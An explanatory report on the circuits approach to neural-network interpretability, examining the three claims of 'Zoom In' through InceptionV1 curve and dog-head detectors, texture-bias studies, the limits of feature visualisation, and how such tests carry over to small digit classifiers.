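# "Zoom In" and the circuits approach to neural networks: its three claims and how well they hold for small classifiers

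## The three claims of "Zoom In" and the networks they are about

The circuits approach is a way of studying artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. Researchers work out what each small part of a trained network responds to, then use the connections to work out how simple parts combine into more complex ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay in the online journal Distill, presents the approach as three claims: networks consist of features that people can understand, the connections between features form circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The six authors worked at OpenAI and drew nearly all their examples from one image classifier, InceptionV1. None of the examples comes from a network as small as a classifier of handwritten digits, and it is not at all obvious that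 what holds for InceptionV1 also holds for networks that small.

### Neurons, weights and training

An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a score for each class. It computes these scores with layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. In InceptionV1 that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, so ReLU(a) = max(0, a).

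Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, use an image of only four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and a bias of 1.1. Its sum is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

and ReLU turns this into 0. The neuron is silent, and the reason is easy to find: the second pixel is bright and its weight is negative, so that one product contributes −115.5. If the second pixel had the value 20 instead of 231, the sum would be 8.7 and so would the output. One could describe this neuron, roughly, as responding to images whose second pixel is dark.

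A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the final scores are hidden layers. Without a function like ReLU between layers, the hidden layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The last layer usually has no ReLU, and its raw scores are called logits. In the Stanford lecture, the four weights above belong to the class "cat", so −96.8 is the logit for cat. Two more sets of weights give 437.9 for dog and 60.75 for ship, so the classifier's output is "dog", the class with the highest logit. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become probabilities of about 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001.

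The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels, averaged over a large set of labelled examples, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights to reduce the loss. The designers of a network decide how it learns but not what any particular neuron will end up computing, so even the people who trained the network have to study it to find out.

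The four-pixel neuron has a separate weight for every pixel. This is wasteful on a large photograph, so image networks mostly use convolution instead. Desai and Li (2025), in a course at the University of Washington, use the example of a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel. A filter 5 pixels wide and 5 high covers 75 of those numbers at a time. It multiplies each number by its own weight, then adds up the results and a bias to produce one number. Sliding the filter across the image gives a 28 by 28 map. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to the same edge in any other. A convolutional layer has many filters, and each filter's map is called a channel. In the literature on circuits, "neuron" (or "unit") means a whole channel, with one set of weights that the network applies at every position.

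### InceptionV1 and the small end of the scale

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built InceptionV1, which they called GoogLeNet, for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). The competition used about 1.2 million labelled training photographs from 1,000 of ImageNet's categories, some of which are hard even for people to tell apart, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights and, adding up the paper's counts for each layer, about 6.8 million parameters. Most of the layers are in "Inception modules", which apply 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters side by side and join the results. Circuits researchers name layers after these modules. For example, "mixed3b" is the second module of the third stage, with 480 channels. A single copy of the network left the right category out of its top five for 10.07% of images. Combining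 seven copies, each applied to 144 crops of every image, reduced this error to 6.67% and won the competition.

InceptionV1 was the state of the art in 2014 and is now an old network, but its size suited the circuits project. When Distill introduced the project, it put the network at around 10,000 neurons and judged that a group of people could still work through them one by one.

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is at the other end of the scale. In *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels with one digit in the centre. Half the digits came from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students, and no writer contributed to both the training and the test set. There are ten classes, and the images have no colour or background, so nearly all the variation is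 in the handwriting.

This report discusses three kinds of network for this task. The simplest has no hidden layer. It has one weight per digit for each of the 784 pixels, plus a bias for each digit, which makes 7,850 numbers. Displaying the 784 weights for "3" as a picture shows which pixels count for a 3 and which count against it. Such a classifier got 12.0% of the test digits wrong in 1998. However long it is trained, it can only draw straight boundaries between classes. Li and colleagues give the example of two classes on a plane, one filling the upper right and lower left quarters and the other filling the remaining two, which no straight line can separate. This is the pattern of XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The usual solution is to add a hidden layer.

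A network with a single hidden layer of 300 neurons had an error rate of 4.7% in 1998, and a later one with 800 neurons and a different loss function had a rate of 1.6%. The 300-neuron version has 238,510 weights and biases, about a thirtieth of InceptionV1's total. LeCun and colleagues call it a 2-layer network because they count layers of weights, while LibreTexts' *A simple network to classify handwritten digits* counts the input as well and calls this design a three-layer network. LeNet-5, the best-known small convolutional network, had an error rate of 0.95%. Szegedy and colleagues note that its design, with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, became the usual one for image networks.

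### The wording of the claims

The first claim is that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", that they correspond to directions, and that they "can be rigorously studied and understood". The essay's glossary defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in one layer. If two neurons have the values 5 and 10, the direction that takes 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second has the value 11. The simplest direction is a single neuron, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others in the layer, and most of the essay's examples are single neurons. "Zoom In" introduces other directions chiefly because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

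The glossary defines a "feature" as "a scalar function of the input", that is, any single number that the network computes from an image. Every neuron in every network is a feature by that definition, so the claim could hardly be false. The claim has more substance when applied to what the glossary calls a "meaningful feature", one that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues allow a meaningful feature to be noisy or imperfect, and they claim that features in neural networks are typically meaningful. Later discussion nearly always uses "feature" in this stronger sense, as does the rest of this report.

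The second claim is that "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits", and that people can study and understand these circuits with the same rigour. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of some of its features and the weights between them in the original network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, and an edge joins two nodes in adjacent layers. Between two ordinary neurons the edge is a single weight, or in a convolutional layer a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Between two directions n₁ and n₂ it is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of all weights between the two layers. Many of these circuits have fewer than a dozen features. The reasoning behind the claim is that each neuron is a weighted sum of neurons in the layer before, followed by ReLU, so someone who knows what the neurons on both sides respond to ought to be able to say what the weights between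 them do.

The third claim, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature could appear in networks that have different designs but the same training images, yet not in networks trained on entirely different tasks. Olah and colleagues put less weight on this claim than on the other two. They describe their evidence for it as anecdotal and say that circuits research could continue if it proved false, though researchers might then have to concentrate on a handful of important models.

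### What kind of claims they are

"Zoom In" calls all three claims "speculative" and notes that the first and third were not wholly new. It presents them both as empirical statements about what neural networks are like and as normative ones about how it is useful to understand them. For example, if half the neurons in a digit classifier had no clear description, that would count against the first claim as an empirical statement. Looking for features might still be the best way to study that classifier if the other half explained most of its answers.

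Olah and colleagues explain why they published claims they were unsure of by comparing them to an early version of cell theory, which Theodor Schwann put forward in 1839, also in three claims. His first two claims survive in modern biology: the cell is the unit of structure and organisation in living things, and it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. His third, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, turned out to be "horribly wrong", in the essay's words. Olah and colleagues conclude that a strong, clear statement is worth making even when it may be false. The essay's title also comes from this comparison. The microscope gave biology new objects to study by making cells visible, and they wondered whether close inspection of neurons and weights might do something similar for neural networks. The comparison is not evidence for the essay's claims, since cell theory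 would have succeeded whether or not neural networks contain understandable features. Nor does it indicate which of the essay's three claims, if any, is wrong.

"Zoom In" makes a more useful argument about how to check such claims. It describes interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, as a field without what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, because its members did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge a result. Some wanted benchmarks that would score interpretability methods, and others wanted to test the methods on users. Both standards are better at showing that a method is useful than that its findings are true. The essay proposes using the standard of natural science, with researchers studying a network as a biologist studies an organism and making falsifiable statements about it. Such statements are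 much easier to make about a few neurons and the weights between them than about a whole network, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

The four-pixel neuron shows both the appeal of this test and a weakness in it. Setting the weight of −0.5 to zero must raise the output on the same image from 0 to 18.7. This prediction is exact, but a person could make it by arithmetic alone, without any idea of what the neuron is for. Only the description in words can really fail. If someone says that a neuron detects curves, then particular weights should matter for curved lines and not for straight ones, and an experiment can show otherwise. "Zoom In" accepts that such statements are much narrower than statements about a network's behaviour, but expresses the hope that, with enough effort, the large statements will break down into small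 ones.

Researchers still organise much of the field, now called mechanistic interpretability, around features, circuits and universality. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sorted research under these three headings in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, and so do works as different as *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025). The definitions have loosened. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) let a feature be any suitable geometric structure in a network's activations, not only a direction. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call universality a fundamental premise of the field, but Barez and colleagues class it as an unproven hypothesis, with better evidence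 that algorithms recur across networks than that internal representations match.

### From large image models to small ones

"Zoom In" takes its examples from InceptionV1 "for now", but Olah and colleagues "believe these claims hold generally". The other networks they mention are AlexNet, VGG19, InceptionV3 and several residual networks, all sizeable image models trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of photographs of places. They report that one kind of feature, the curve detector, appears in every "non-trivial" vision model they had examined carefully. They do not define "non-trivial", and a digit classifier with one hidden layer might well not qualify.

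Small networks should, in principle, be the easiest place to test the claims. A researcher with 7,850 or even 238,510 parameters to account for can hope to describe the entire network, whereas the researchers studying InceptionV1 could describe only parts of it. But a digit classifier differs from InceptionV1 in more than size. It has fewer layers in which to build complex features out of simple ones, it often has no convolution, and its training images are far less varied. Because these differences tend to occur together, when the neurons of a small classifier can't be interpreted, the cause could be its size, its design or its data. Identifying the cause requires experiments that change one of these at a time.

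## Features: what it takes to show that a neuron detects something

Suppose that a hidden neuron in a digit classifier has high values for most 7s and low values for most other digits. Calling it a 7 detector could mean three things. The weakest claim is that the neuron's value tends to be high when the image shows a 7. A stronger claim is about what in the image causes the high value. The neuron might respond to a horizontal bar near the top, which 7s usually have, and respond just as strongly to the top of a 5. The third claim is about how the neuron affects the classifier's answer. The later weights might turn a high value into evidence for 7, or for both 7 and 5, or they might be so small that the neuron hardly affects any answer.

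"Zoom In" defines a feature as meaningful only if the property itself causes the neuron to respond. To call features the fundamental units of a network, one must also show that the network uses them. Olah and colleagues describe a field divided over whether neurons meet even the first requirement. Many researchers took meaningful neurons almost for granted, while others suspected that the reported cases were mistakes. Curve detectors made a good test case because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors of ears or faces, which many doubt.

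### Seven arguments about ten neurons

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation, which respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. "Zoom In" lists seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) worked through the arguments that don't depend on weights, doing the most laborious experiments on a single neuron, 3b:379 (channel 379 of mixed3b). They also asked whether the neurons respond to curves of all kinds, whether they respond to anything else, and whether the ten together cover every orientation.

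The first kind of evidence is feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's value. For the curve detectors it always produces curves, even with an added term that rewards variety among the images. Olah and colleagues treat this as evidence that curves cause the neuron to fire (take a value above zero), because everything in the final image is there to make it fire. The images do show that a curve can make the neuron fire, but they push it to extreme values, and something else might cause the lower values that occur with ordinary photographs. The images also contain short lines perpendicular to the curve, which Cammarata and colleagues call "combing". They suggest several explanations without favouring any, so "curve" is not quite a full description of even this carefully studied feature.

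The second argument uses dataset examples, which are real images ranked by how strongly the neuron fires. 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases across ImageNet, usually weakly. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's values, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves in an opposing orientation. The images that made the neuron fire strongly were reliably curves. But strong firing is so rare that most curves in ImageNet seemed to be in cases where the neuron fired weakly or not at all.

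To decide which cases matter, Cammarata and colleagues weighted each value by its frequency. A value of 500 that occurs once in a thousand images adds as much to the neuron's average output as a value of 5 that occurs once in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and have some evidence for this. To see what made 3b:379 fire, they multiplied the value of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight, and this revealed a faint curve in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. However, this uses the neuron's own inputs to correct labels that were supposed to be an independent check on it. The 55% is good evidence that curves are the main thing the neuron correlates with, but it comes from one person's labels for one neuron, and it doesn't rule out that the neuron also responds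 to other things.

Dataset examples alone can't establish cause. Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are clocks, so it could be a clock detector. Synthetic images, the third argument, address this problem. Cammarata and colleagues drew simple curves of varying orientation and curvature, and some drawings raised the neuron's value to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Brightness and colour made little difference. Angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the corner became rounder. This is the best evidence of cause among the seven arguments, since the experimenter controls everything in the image, but it only covers shapes that someone thought to draw. Barely visible changes to a curve can also shift the response by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" is a better description of the neuron's general behaviour than of its response to a particular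 image.

For the fourth argument, joint tuning, the researchers rotated photographs that excite one of the detectors. As the photograph turns, that detector's value falls and the detector for the next orientation starts to fire. Rotation doesn't change colours or textures, so a neuron that responded to those would have kept firing. The ten detectors leave some gaps in the full circle of orientations, which neurons that respond to two orientations help to fill.

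The last three arguments depend on the weights, which the next section covers. The fifth is about how the network computes a curve detector from earlier line and curve detectors, which excite it where their orientations match its own. This explains why curves make it fire. It also helps show whether anything else does, since any other cause would have to act through the same weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause, though they didn't understand the role of many small weights.

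Only the sixth argument directly concerns how the network uses the curve detectors. The later neurons they connect to strongly include detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, all of which involve curves. This is evidence about the next step in the computation, not about the network's final answer. Ablation would test the detectors' effect on the final answer more directly, by replacing their values with fixed ones and counting how many more photographs the network gets wrong.

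The seventh argument is to build a replacement by hand. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small network themselves, using what they had learned about how InceptionV1 detects curves. On synthetic curves, its neurons approximate the responses of InceptionV1's own curve detectors across a range of radii and orientations. The researchers would be unlikely to manage this if they had misunderstood the original neurons, so the result supports their account of what causes those neurons to fire. One can also test how InceptionV1 uses its curve detectors by replacing them with the handmade ones and measuring how much accuracy remains.

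### Two harder cases

Anyone might have expected to find curve detectors, which raises the worry that researchers recognise only features they already have in mind. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a that nobody had predicted. Each responds when one side of its part of the image has fine, rapidly changing detail and the other side is smooth. Typical examples are the feathers on a hummingbird's head, or the lattice of a microphone, in front of a blurred background.

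The same tests work here with small changes. Feature visualisation produces images with fine detail on only one side, and this again holds with a reward for variety. The researchers varied the orientation of the pattern in the synthetic images and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. The synthetic images were a real test of the description because they contained only the property in question.

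These neurons also show why cause and use need separate evidence. They fire in response to a change in frequency, meaning the level of detail in the image. Many dataset examples show this change where an object ends and the background begins, but the neurons also fire where there is no such boundary, for instance between the brushed metal of an MP3 player and its shiny screen. Even so, the network seems to use them mainly to detect boundaries. Of the twenty neurons in the next layer with the largest weights from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries of some kind.

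The pose-invariant dog-head detector is a neuron in a later layer that, according to Olah and colleagues, responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. Its feature visualisation shows parts of a head from several angles at once, which is geometrically impossible, and its dataset examples are dog heads. Olah and colleagues consider these two kinds of evidence together "already quite a strong argument". Other tests are harder to run than they were for curves, because a curve's orientation and radius can be varied one at a time, whereas synthetic dog heads require a 3D model. The network's weights can still be used as evidence, and they show separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right.

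The evidence that dog heads cause this neuron to fire is weaker than the equivalent evidence for curve detectors. A neuron that responded to fur, or to eyes, fur and a nose in any arrangement, would also have dog heads among its top images. The separate left and right pathways count against this, because a network that ignored arrangement would not need them. But "Zoom In" also mentions that parts of a head influence the later neurons through routes that bypass the two pathways. One could settle the question by cutting photographs of dog heads into pieces, shuffling the pieces and seeing whether the neuron still fires.

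### The objection from texture

Some researchers suspected that whole networks work in this way, recognising objects more by texture than by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. InceptionV1 was one of the four convolutional networks (CNNs) tested. When its answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the texture 68.8% of the time. People chose the shape in 95.9% of such cases. The bias depended heavily on the training images. ResNet-50, a deeper network, went from 22% shape decisions to 81% after training on a version of ImageNet whose textures came from random paintings.

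Later work has weakened the conclusion that these networks depend mainly on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two kinds in conflict. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture but preserved edges. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of small parts, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. Newer training methods raised the network's figure to 62%. At the image size they used, each piece of the finer grid is about 37 pixels wide, too small to hold much of a curve with a radius of 60 pixels. The drop with the finer grid is therefore consistent with a network that depends on features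 like curves, although shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet.

Neither experiment is conclusive. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the ratio of shape to texture answers does not show how often a network recognises either. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they identified the shape in only 4% of the mixed images and the texture in 21%. With new images that contained either a clear shape or a clear texture, the figures were 46% and 63%. Kim and colleagues also argue that Burgert and colleagues' method does not fully account for low-level texture. The evidence suggests that ImageNet networks use both shape and texture, and that the shapes they use are often those of small parts.

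None of this refutes the first claim of "Zoom In". People can describe texture in words, so a fur detector is as meaningful a feature as a curve detector. All three experiments measured the answers of whole networks, and a network can contain curve detectors and still give texture more weight in its final decision. The objection is stronger against particular labels, especially those of later neurons like the dog-head detector, whose names imply that shape makes them fire.

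### How far to trust a feature visualisation

"Zoom In" relies heavily on feature visualisation, both as evidence of what causes a neuron to fire and as a quick way to name every neuron. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how much people learn from it. They showed participants nine reference images for a neuron in InceptionV1, then two copies of a photograph, each with a patch of average colour covering a different place. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the neuron more. Guessing would get 50% right, but participants with no reference images got 60%, presumably by noticing which patch hid something important. Participants shown feature visualisations got 67%, and those shown other kinds of reference image, including ordinary dataset examples, got between 66% and 67%. The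 two experts who had designed the experiment did only slightly better.

Visualisations therefore help a little, but no more than photographs do, even though they are supposed to have the advantage of isolating causes. The averages hide large differences between neurons. One neuron that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern was easy, while others were close to chance. The experiment is therefore a stronger argument against naming an arbitrary neuron from its visualisation than against the curve detectors, which plenty of other evidence supports.

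A visualisation can also be completely misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed this by adding a few neurons to InceptionV1. Suppose that neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. A separate classifier gives E = 1 for a natural photograph and E = 0 for an image from the visualisation procedure. The new neuron A is then

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

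where k is larger than any value that D or F can take. With k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8, a photograph gives A = 0 + 8 = 8, the feather neuron's value, while a visualisation gives A = 3 + 0 = 3, the doughnut neuron's value. Visualising A produces a doughnut, although on photographs A responds only to feathers. The trick works because the two kinds of image are easy to tell apart: the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues applied it to the entire last layer, and the network's accuracy only fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

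A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant here because it used an ordinary InceptionV1, and nobody had tampered with the one Olah and colleagues studied. It compared how the network processes photographs of a class and visualisations of the same class. Similarity was scaled so that 1 matched two photographs of the same class and 0 matched photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the network's processing of an airplane visualisation resembled its processing of airplane photographs about as little as its processing of cat photographs does. Photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes did not show a comparable drop, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the low scores.

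That experiment used only neurons in the last layer, which represent whole classes. Curve detectors are much closer to the pixels, and tests with drawn curves confirm what their visualisations suggest. There is more reason to doubt the dog-head detector's visualisation, because it has to pass through more layers and fewer independent tests support it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples. "Zoom In" does combine these methods, but its statement that feature visualisation "establishes a causal link" is too strong if the link is meant to hold for photographs.

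Combining methods can still fail if someone has deliberately altered the network. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, retrained image classifiers so that the visualisations and the top dataset examples changed together, while also pushing the networks to keep their original outputs. Circuits extracted by an automatic pruning method were fairly robust to this attack, but a second attack, aimed at the pruning method's scores, changed the circuits too. These results matter for anyone auditing a network from an untrusted source. They show that several methods can agree and still be wrong, but not that this is likely in a network trained in the normal way.

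A more ordinary danger is that a neuron also fires for a second reason, but too rarely for anyone to notice. Olah and colleagues concede that their seven arguments "don't fully exclude" this for the curve detectors, and argue only that any second cause would have to be rare or weak. They know of polysemantic neurons, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A cause that is rare in ImageNet might also be common in other images. Sometimes, though, an apparent second cause means that the description is wrong. Neuron 4a:406 looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles until Cammarata and colleagues examined its dataset examples, which were the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They now describe it as a detector of tilted circles.

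### The tests on a digit classifier

Most of the seven tests also work on a digit classifier with one hidden layer, and some become easier. Dataset examples are easier to use because a researcher can compute a neuron's value for every training image instead of a sample, and every image already has a label. Synthetic images are also easy to make, because a few strokes are enough. To find out whether the neuron from the beginning of this section responds to 7s or to a bar at the top, the researcher can draw the bar by itself, erase it from a 7, or add it to a 1.

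Feature visualisation is no longer worth running. Before ReLU, a neuron in the hidden layer is a weighted sum of pixels, so the image that excites it most is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. This image shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues prove that even for weighted sums, knowing the highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them is not generally enough to predict the other values. For example, with pixel brightness between 0 and 1, one neuron might output the brightness of the first pixel, and another might output 1 minus the brightness of the second. Both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 in the opposite case. But when both pixels are white, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. A picture of the weights that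 includes their sizes removes this ambiguity.

The same picture also replaces the fifth argument, about how the network computes the feature, because the hidden layer has no earlier features to build on. Cammarata and colleagues trust their conclusion about curves largely because many different methods agree. Here two of their seven arguments become one, so there are fewer independent methods to compare. In a small convolutional network such as LeNet-5, the two arguments stay separate because later layers combine earlier features.

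Even seeing all of a neuron's weights does not rule out a second cause of its firing. If a bar at the top adds 5 to the sum, a stroke at the bottom left also adds 5, and the bias is −4, either one alone makes the neuron fire. An accurate description would have to mention both.

Joint tuning under rotation is a poor test for digits, because they are nearly always upright and a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. The network also has separate weights for each position, so there is no particular reason to expect a family of neurons that differ only in orientation. A better test would vary a stroke as handwriting does, by shifting it a pixel or two, slanting it or thickening it, to see whether the neuron's value changes gradually and whether another neuron starts to respond instead.

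How the network uses a neuron is much easier to study in a small digit classifier than in InceptionV1. Each hidden neuron has ten outgoing weights, one for each digit. If its value is 4 and its weight to the logit for 7 is 0.5, setting the neuron to zero lowers that logit by exactly 2. Repeating this ablation on all the test images shows how many answers depend on the neuron. A researcher who believes that a neuron detects a bar at the top can also replace its trained weights with handwritten ones, positive along the bar and negative just below it, and count the errors again.

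## Circuits: reading an algorithm from the weights

The hidden neuron in the last example and the logit for 7, connected by a weight of 0.5, form the smallest kind of circuit. The second claim of "Zoom In" is mostly about larger circuits, whose weights researchers should be able to read as steps in a procedure. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare this to reconstructing a computer program from its compiled form, where someone has to work out what each stored value stands for before the instructions make sense. Researchers had often displayed first-layer weights as pictures but had rarely looked at the weights between hidden layers, where a number such as 0.5 means little until someone has labelled the neurons at both ends.

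### The weight between two features

A circuit, as a subgraph of the network, has features for nodes and weights for edges. To calculate the weight of an edge, let W be the matrix of weights between two adjacent layers, with one row for each neuron in the later layer and one column for each neuron in the earlier one. If u is a direction in the earlier layer and v is a direction in the later one, both written as columns of numbers, the weight from u to v is

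vᵀWu

The glossary's n₁Wn₂ᵀ is the same formula with the directions written as rows and W transposed. Suppose that each layer has two neurons, that the rows of W are (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and that u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6). Then

Wu = (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8, −1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8) = (2.0, 1.8)

vᵀWu = 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 2.68

Each unit of u in the earlier layer therefore adds 2.68 to the value along v. If u is the first neuron of its layer and v is the second neuron of the next, the formula gives a single entry of W, here −1. The formula applies to the sums before ReLU, which then acts on each neuron separately.

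In a convolutional layer, each edge is a grid of weights. Take an invented case in which an early neuron detects small arches (∩) and a later neuron has these weights from it:

```
 0   2   2   2   0
 2  -1  -1  -1   2
 2   0   0   0   2
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

The later neuron also has a bias of −5. If the image contains a large arch, the early neuron might have the value 1 at each of the seven positions with a weight of 2, and 0 elsewhere. The later neuron then outputs 14 − 5 = 9. A straight line along the top row might give the early neuron a value of only 0.5 at all five positions. The sum is then 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. If the large arch is one row too low, the sum is 1 − 5 = −4, so the later neuron outputs 0 here, but it outputs 9 one position further down. Anyone who knows that the early neuron detects small arches can see from the grid of weights that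 the later neuron detects a large one.

### Building curves out of smaller curves

The real weights between curve detectors look much like this. *Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata and colleagues, describes neurons that respond to curves in four successive layers of InceptionV1. The first layer, conv2d2, has neurons for small concentric curves and for "combed edges", which are lines with several shorter lines sticking out of them. The second, mixed3a, has early curve detectors that already resemble the ten in the third layer, mixed3b. Those ten get most of their input from the early curve detectors and from line detectors, through a 5 by 5 convolution.

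Olah and colleagues found that the weights between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation are strongly positive in the shape of the curve itself, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The later neuron adds up evidence from short pieces of curve along the path of a longer one. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the curve where the early detector fits better. If the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. The whole arrangement rotates with the orientation of the later detector.

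The early detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, a response that Cammarata and colleagues call an "echo". The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, and the negative weights may be the reason. Suppose a texture of small cups (∪) fills the window in the example above, and the arch detector responds to it at half strength everywhere. The weighted sum is 5.5, so with the bias the later neuron would wrongly fire with a value of 0.5. A second grid, from an early detector of cups, could prevent this with a weight of −1 at the same seven positions. If the cup detector has the value 1 everywhere, it contributes −7, and the later neuron stays silent.

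### Dog heads facing left and right

The curve circuit needs only two layers, but the dog-head pathways discussed in the previous section belong to a circuit that spans four. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored sets of neurons, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step the two sets inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Some of these neurons respond to a head together with a neck, and the weights from head detectors excite them only on the side where the head should be. Finally, a neuron with positive weights from both sets responds to a head facing either way. The areas where left-facing and right-facing heads excite this neuron extend in different directions from the centre, so that the snouts can meet at the same point.

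A much simplified version shows why the inhibition matters. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at some position, and let the final neuron compute

D = ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

With L = 5 and R = 1, D is 4 + 0 = 4, and with the values swapped it is 0 + 4 = 4. If the parts of a head are jumbled, so that L and R are both 3, D is 0. A cruder detector that computed L + R would output 6 in all three cases. Olah and colleagues note that the real circuit therefore has some properties of XOR, and they were somewhat surprised that training could produce it.

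### Motifs

Olah and colleagues call the dog-head pattern "unioning over cases" because the network detects two cases separately and then combines them. It is a circuit motif, an abstract pattern that recurs in many circuits. They borrowed the term "motif" from systems biology, where it refers to wiring patterns that recur in networks such as those that control genes. Someone who has understood a motif once can recognise it elsewhere, and "Zoom In" suggests that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits. Another motif is superposition, as when the network spreads a car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

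Equivariance is the motif with the most evidence. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output, or f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in some set. Convolution guarantees this for shifts, so if a curve moves to the right, the channel's response to it moves to the right too. InceptionV1's design doesn't guarantee equivariance for rotation, but its ten curve detectors are approximately equivariant because rotating the image roughly passes the values from each detector to the next.

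*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that the weights have matching symmetries. The high-low frequency detectors from the previous section get most of their input from two groups of neurons that have no orientation, one for fine detail and one for smooth areas. Each detector has positive weights from the first group on one side and from the second on the other, and rotating this pattern produces the rest of the family. Neurons with an orientation can also combine into one without. For example, detectors of a boundary between green and purple, at various orientations, combine into a neuron for a green centre surrounded by purple. Rotated families are common in the early layers, while mirrored pairs like the dog heads are more common in the middle ones.

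These symmetries make a network easier to read, since one template describes many neurons. They also make exceptions easy to overlook. Olah and colleagues warn that one member of a family may have slightly different connections. They chose the four curve detectors in their diagrams for their clean weights and evenly spaced orientations, so a typical circuit is messier than the ones shown.

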